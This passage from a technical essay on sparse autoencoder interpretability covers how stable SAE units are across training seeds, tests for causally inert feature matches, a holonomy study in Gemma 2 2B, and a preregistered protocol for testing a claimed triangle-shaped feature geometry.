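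Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each unit had a match in other runs, defined as a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of units reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The share of these rarely matched units fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no rarely matched units, but they explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the TopK SAEs.

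The unstable units still have some structure. Their columns concentrate in fewer dimensions than those of stable units, and the main directions they span in one SAE also describe the unstable units' columns in another SAE well. In an artificial test with 32 dimensions, 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane, but split it into different units in each training run, so those units reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

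To compare the subspaces that two groups of units span, let $U$ and $V$ be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace. For $r$-dimensional subspaces of an $n$-dimensional space, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\|U^\top V\|_F^2,$$

the average share of one subspace's squared length that lies in the other. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $r/n$ for random ones. For two planes in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, chance gives 0.0009, so even a moderate overlap is striking. The unstable units in GPT-2 fill roughly 60 per cent of its dimensions, where chance alone gives an overlap of 0.6.

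| Measurement | Can it survive a new dictionary? |
|---|---|
| Shape of the activation cloud | Yes, because it does not involve the SAE |
| Subspace that a group of units spans | Often, even if none of its units reappears |
| Angles between particular units, or their activation regions | Only if those units are stable |
| Number of units that tile a curve, and where each one lies | Usually not |

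Training SAEs with different random seeds can also help to tell a triangle from a disc. A disc has no special points, so the units can end up at different angles in each SAE. If the data gather at three corners, the units should end up at the same corners in every SAE.

The runs must start from different weights, however. A shared k-means start can make dictionaries agree, as the Archetypal SAE shows. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs is weaker evidence than agreement between SAEs started from different seeds.

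### Interventions on matched units

A unit can recur in every run and still not respond to the feature that its direction matches. Bal measured this in a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, using SAEs with 128 units. Bal matched each feature to the unit whose column had the highest absolute cosine with the feature's direction, and counted a cosine of at least 0.90 as recovery. Bal then applied three tests to each match.

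1. Present the feature alone and count how often the unit is active.
2. Set the unit to zero, then divide the drop in the feature's output by the average change in the other outputs.
3. Switch the unit on when the feature is absent, and compare the effects in the same way.

Bal calls a match causally inert if the unit is never active when the feature is present. This was true of 2 of the 22 matches in a good SAE with four active units per input, and of 17 of the 22 in a deliberately poor one with 13. The paper's abstract describes these 17 as 77 per cent of the features that passed the recovery bar, but that can't be right, because only about 11 per cent of features passed the bar in SAEs of this kind.

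A second run with fixed numerical settings gave more modest figures. In the good SAE, all 22 features met the threshold and 2 of them were inert. In the poor SAE, 18 met it and 3 were inert. The number that met the threshold in the poor SAE changed so much between runs that its results are weak evidence for any other conclusion.

The good SAE's two failures are more instructive because they occurred despite cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The toy model stored features 1 and 8 as an antipodal pair, and the SAE had a single column for both. The unit with that column was active whenever feature 1 was present and never for feature 8, so setting it to zero had no effect on feature 8. But forcing it to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changed the average other output. Someone steering the model could therefore use this unit to produce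 feature 8, but a monitor that relied on it would miss that feature.

All five inert matches in the second run were antipodal pairs, so requiring a positive cosine would have rejected them before any intervention. The lesson is to keep the sign when matching directions and to count activations before interpreting a match.

Bal also ran the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts passed and one of them was inert, so the true inert rate could be anywhere from under 1 to 58 per cent. For the seven, removing the unit typically changed its own concept's words only 1.6 times as much as other concepts' words. One unit was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so a "nearest unit" may be a general-purpose direction that provides little information about the concept.

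### Fixing the prediction in advance

An analyst who tries enough geometric measures will find a pattern. If a shape passes the earlier checks, the analyst should therefore test it on new data, after writing down the measure and the rules for judging the result. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) gives an example of what such a test can reveal.

Holonomy is the rotation of an arrow after someone carries it around a closed loop without turning it along the way. On a flat sheet, the rotation is zero. On a globe, an arrow carried from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole rotates by 90 degrees. Dividing the rotation by the area inside the loop gives a measure of curvature. Richards drew small loops in planes of activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B and measured how the next layer curved those planes.

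The prediction was that meaningful planes would have more holonomy. The study compared three kinds of plane at 390 points taken from Wikipedia text:

- planes spanned by two SAE units that were active at that point,
- planes spanned by one active and one inactive unit,
- planes spanned by two random directions.

It measured each at two magnitudes, for 2,340 measurements in all. Magnitude here means how far the activation vector reaches into the plane, which might affect holonomy regardless of what the directions mean. Before looking at the measurements, Richards set a minimum effect size. The prediction would stand only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lay above that minimum, and would fail if the whole interval lay below it.

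Contrary to the prediction, planes of two active units had about 25 per cent less holonomy than the mixed planes. The difference was −0.294 on the analysis's logarithmic scale, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149. Richards could not test the predicted order of all three kinds of plane because the random planes did not overlap enough with the others in magnitude, so that verdict was undefined under the rules.

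The study's design also does not support treating this result as evidence that meaning flattens the space. Richards chose the most strongly active pair available for each active plane, so activation strength differs along with the number of active units. The arrangement of the dictionary and distortions in how the loop carries the arrow could also explain the result. The study used one SAE and one pair of layers, so the obvious next step is to repeat it with other seeds.

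### A protocol for a claimed triangle

Suppose a search finds three SAE units in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that respond to first-, second- and third-person text. The claim is that activation vectors fill a triangle with one corner per unit, and that the network treats positions inside the triangle as mixtures. The thresholds in this protocol are judgement calls, but the analyst has to set them before collecting new data.

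1. **Write a selection rule that works for any dictionary.** For each grammatical person, take the unit with the highest F1 on labelled passages. Exclude units that are active on fewer than 50 of them.
2. **Collect 4,000 new passages** without using the SAE to choose them, and include many that mix persons. Take one activation vector from each. Use half to select the units and half to measure the shape.
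3. **Measure the shape.** Project the activation vectors, not the reconstructions, onto the plane parallel to the triangle with corners $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$. Drop the outermost 1 per cent and divide the area of the convex hull by that of the smallest triangle around it. The ratio is 1 for a triangle, 0.60 for a disc and 0.50 for a parallelogram. The prediction is at least 0.8. Three tight clusters also score close to 1, so at least half the points must have no barycentric weight above 0.8. In an evenly filled triangle, 88 per cent of points meet this condition.
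4. **Run the baselines.** Measure 199 random triples of live units with similar activation frequencies. Then apply the selection rule to an SAE with a frozen random decoder, to a fully randomised network, and to one that keeps its trained embeddings.
5. **Train ten more SAEs** from different starting weights on at least 500 million tokens each. At the speed that Korznikov and colleagues report, this takes about five days on one A100 processor. If all ten show the triangle, its true rate of recurrence is above 74 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.
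6. **Intervene on 500 passages.** Move each activation vector to every corner and to the middle of every edge, leaving everything outside the plane unchanged. Record the probabilities of first-, second- and third-person pronouns. As a control, move each vector equally far in 20 random directions.

The claim that the points form a triangle fails if the ratio or the share of mixed points misses its threshold, or if ten or more random triples score as high. If the triangle is equally clear in the randomised network, the text or the architecture is enough to explain it. If it is equally clear only in the randomised version that keeps the trained embeddings, the later layers need not have computed it. An equally clear triangle with the frozen decoder refutes the claim about the units, though the activation vectors may still form a triangle. Fewer than eight successes in ten new SAEs would refute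 the claim that the units reliably recover it.

The intervention can refute the remaining claims. Moving the activation to a corner should raise the probability of that corner's pronouns more than any random move does. If one corner fails this test, the network uses at most a line segment, which is what remained of Levinson's best candidate. If the probabilities at the middle of an edge are closer to the geometric mean of the two corners' values than to their arithmetic mean, that would refute the mixture reading.
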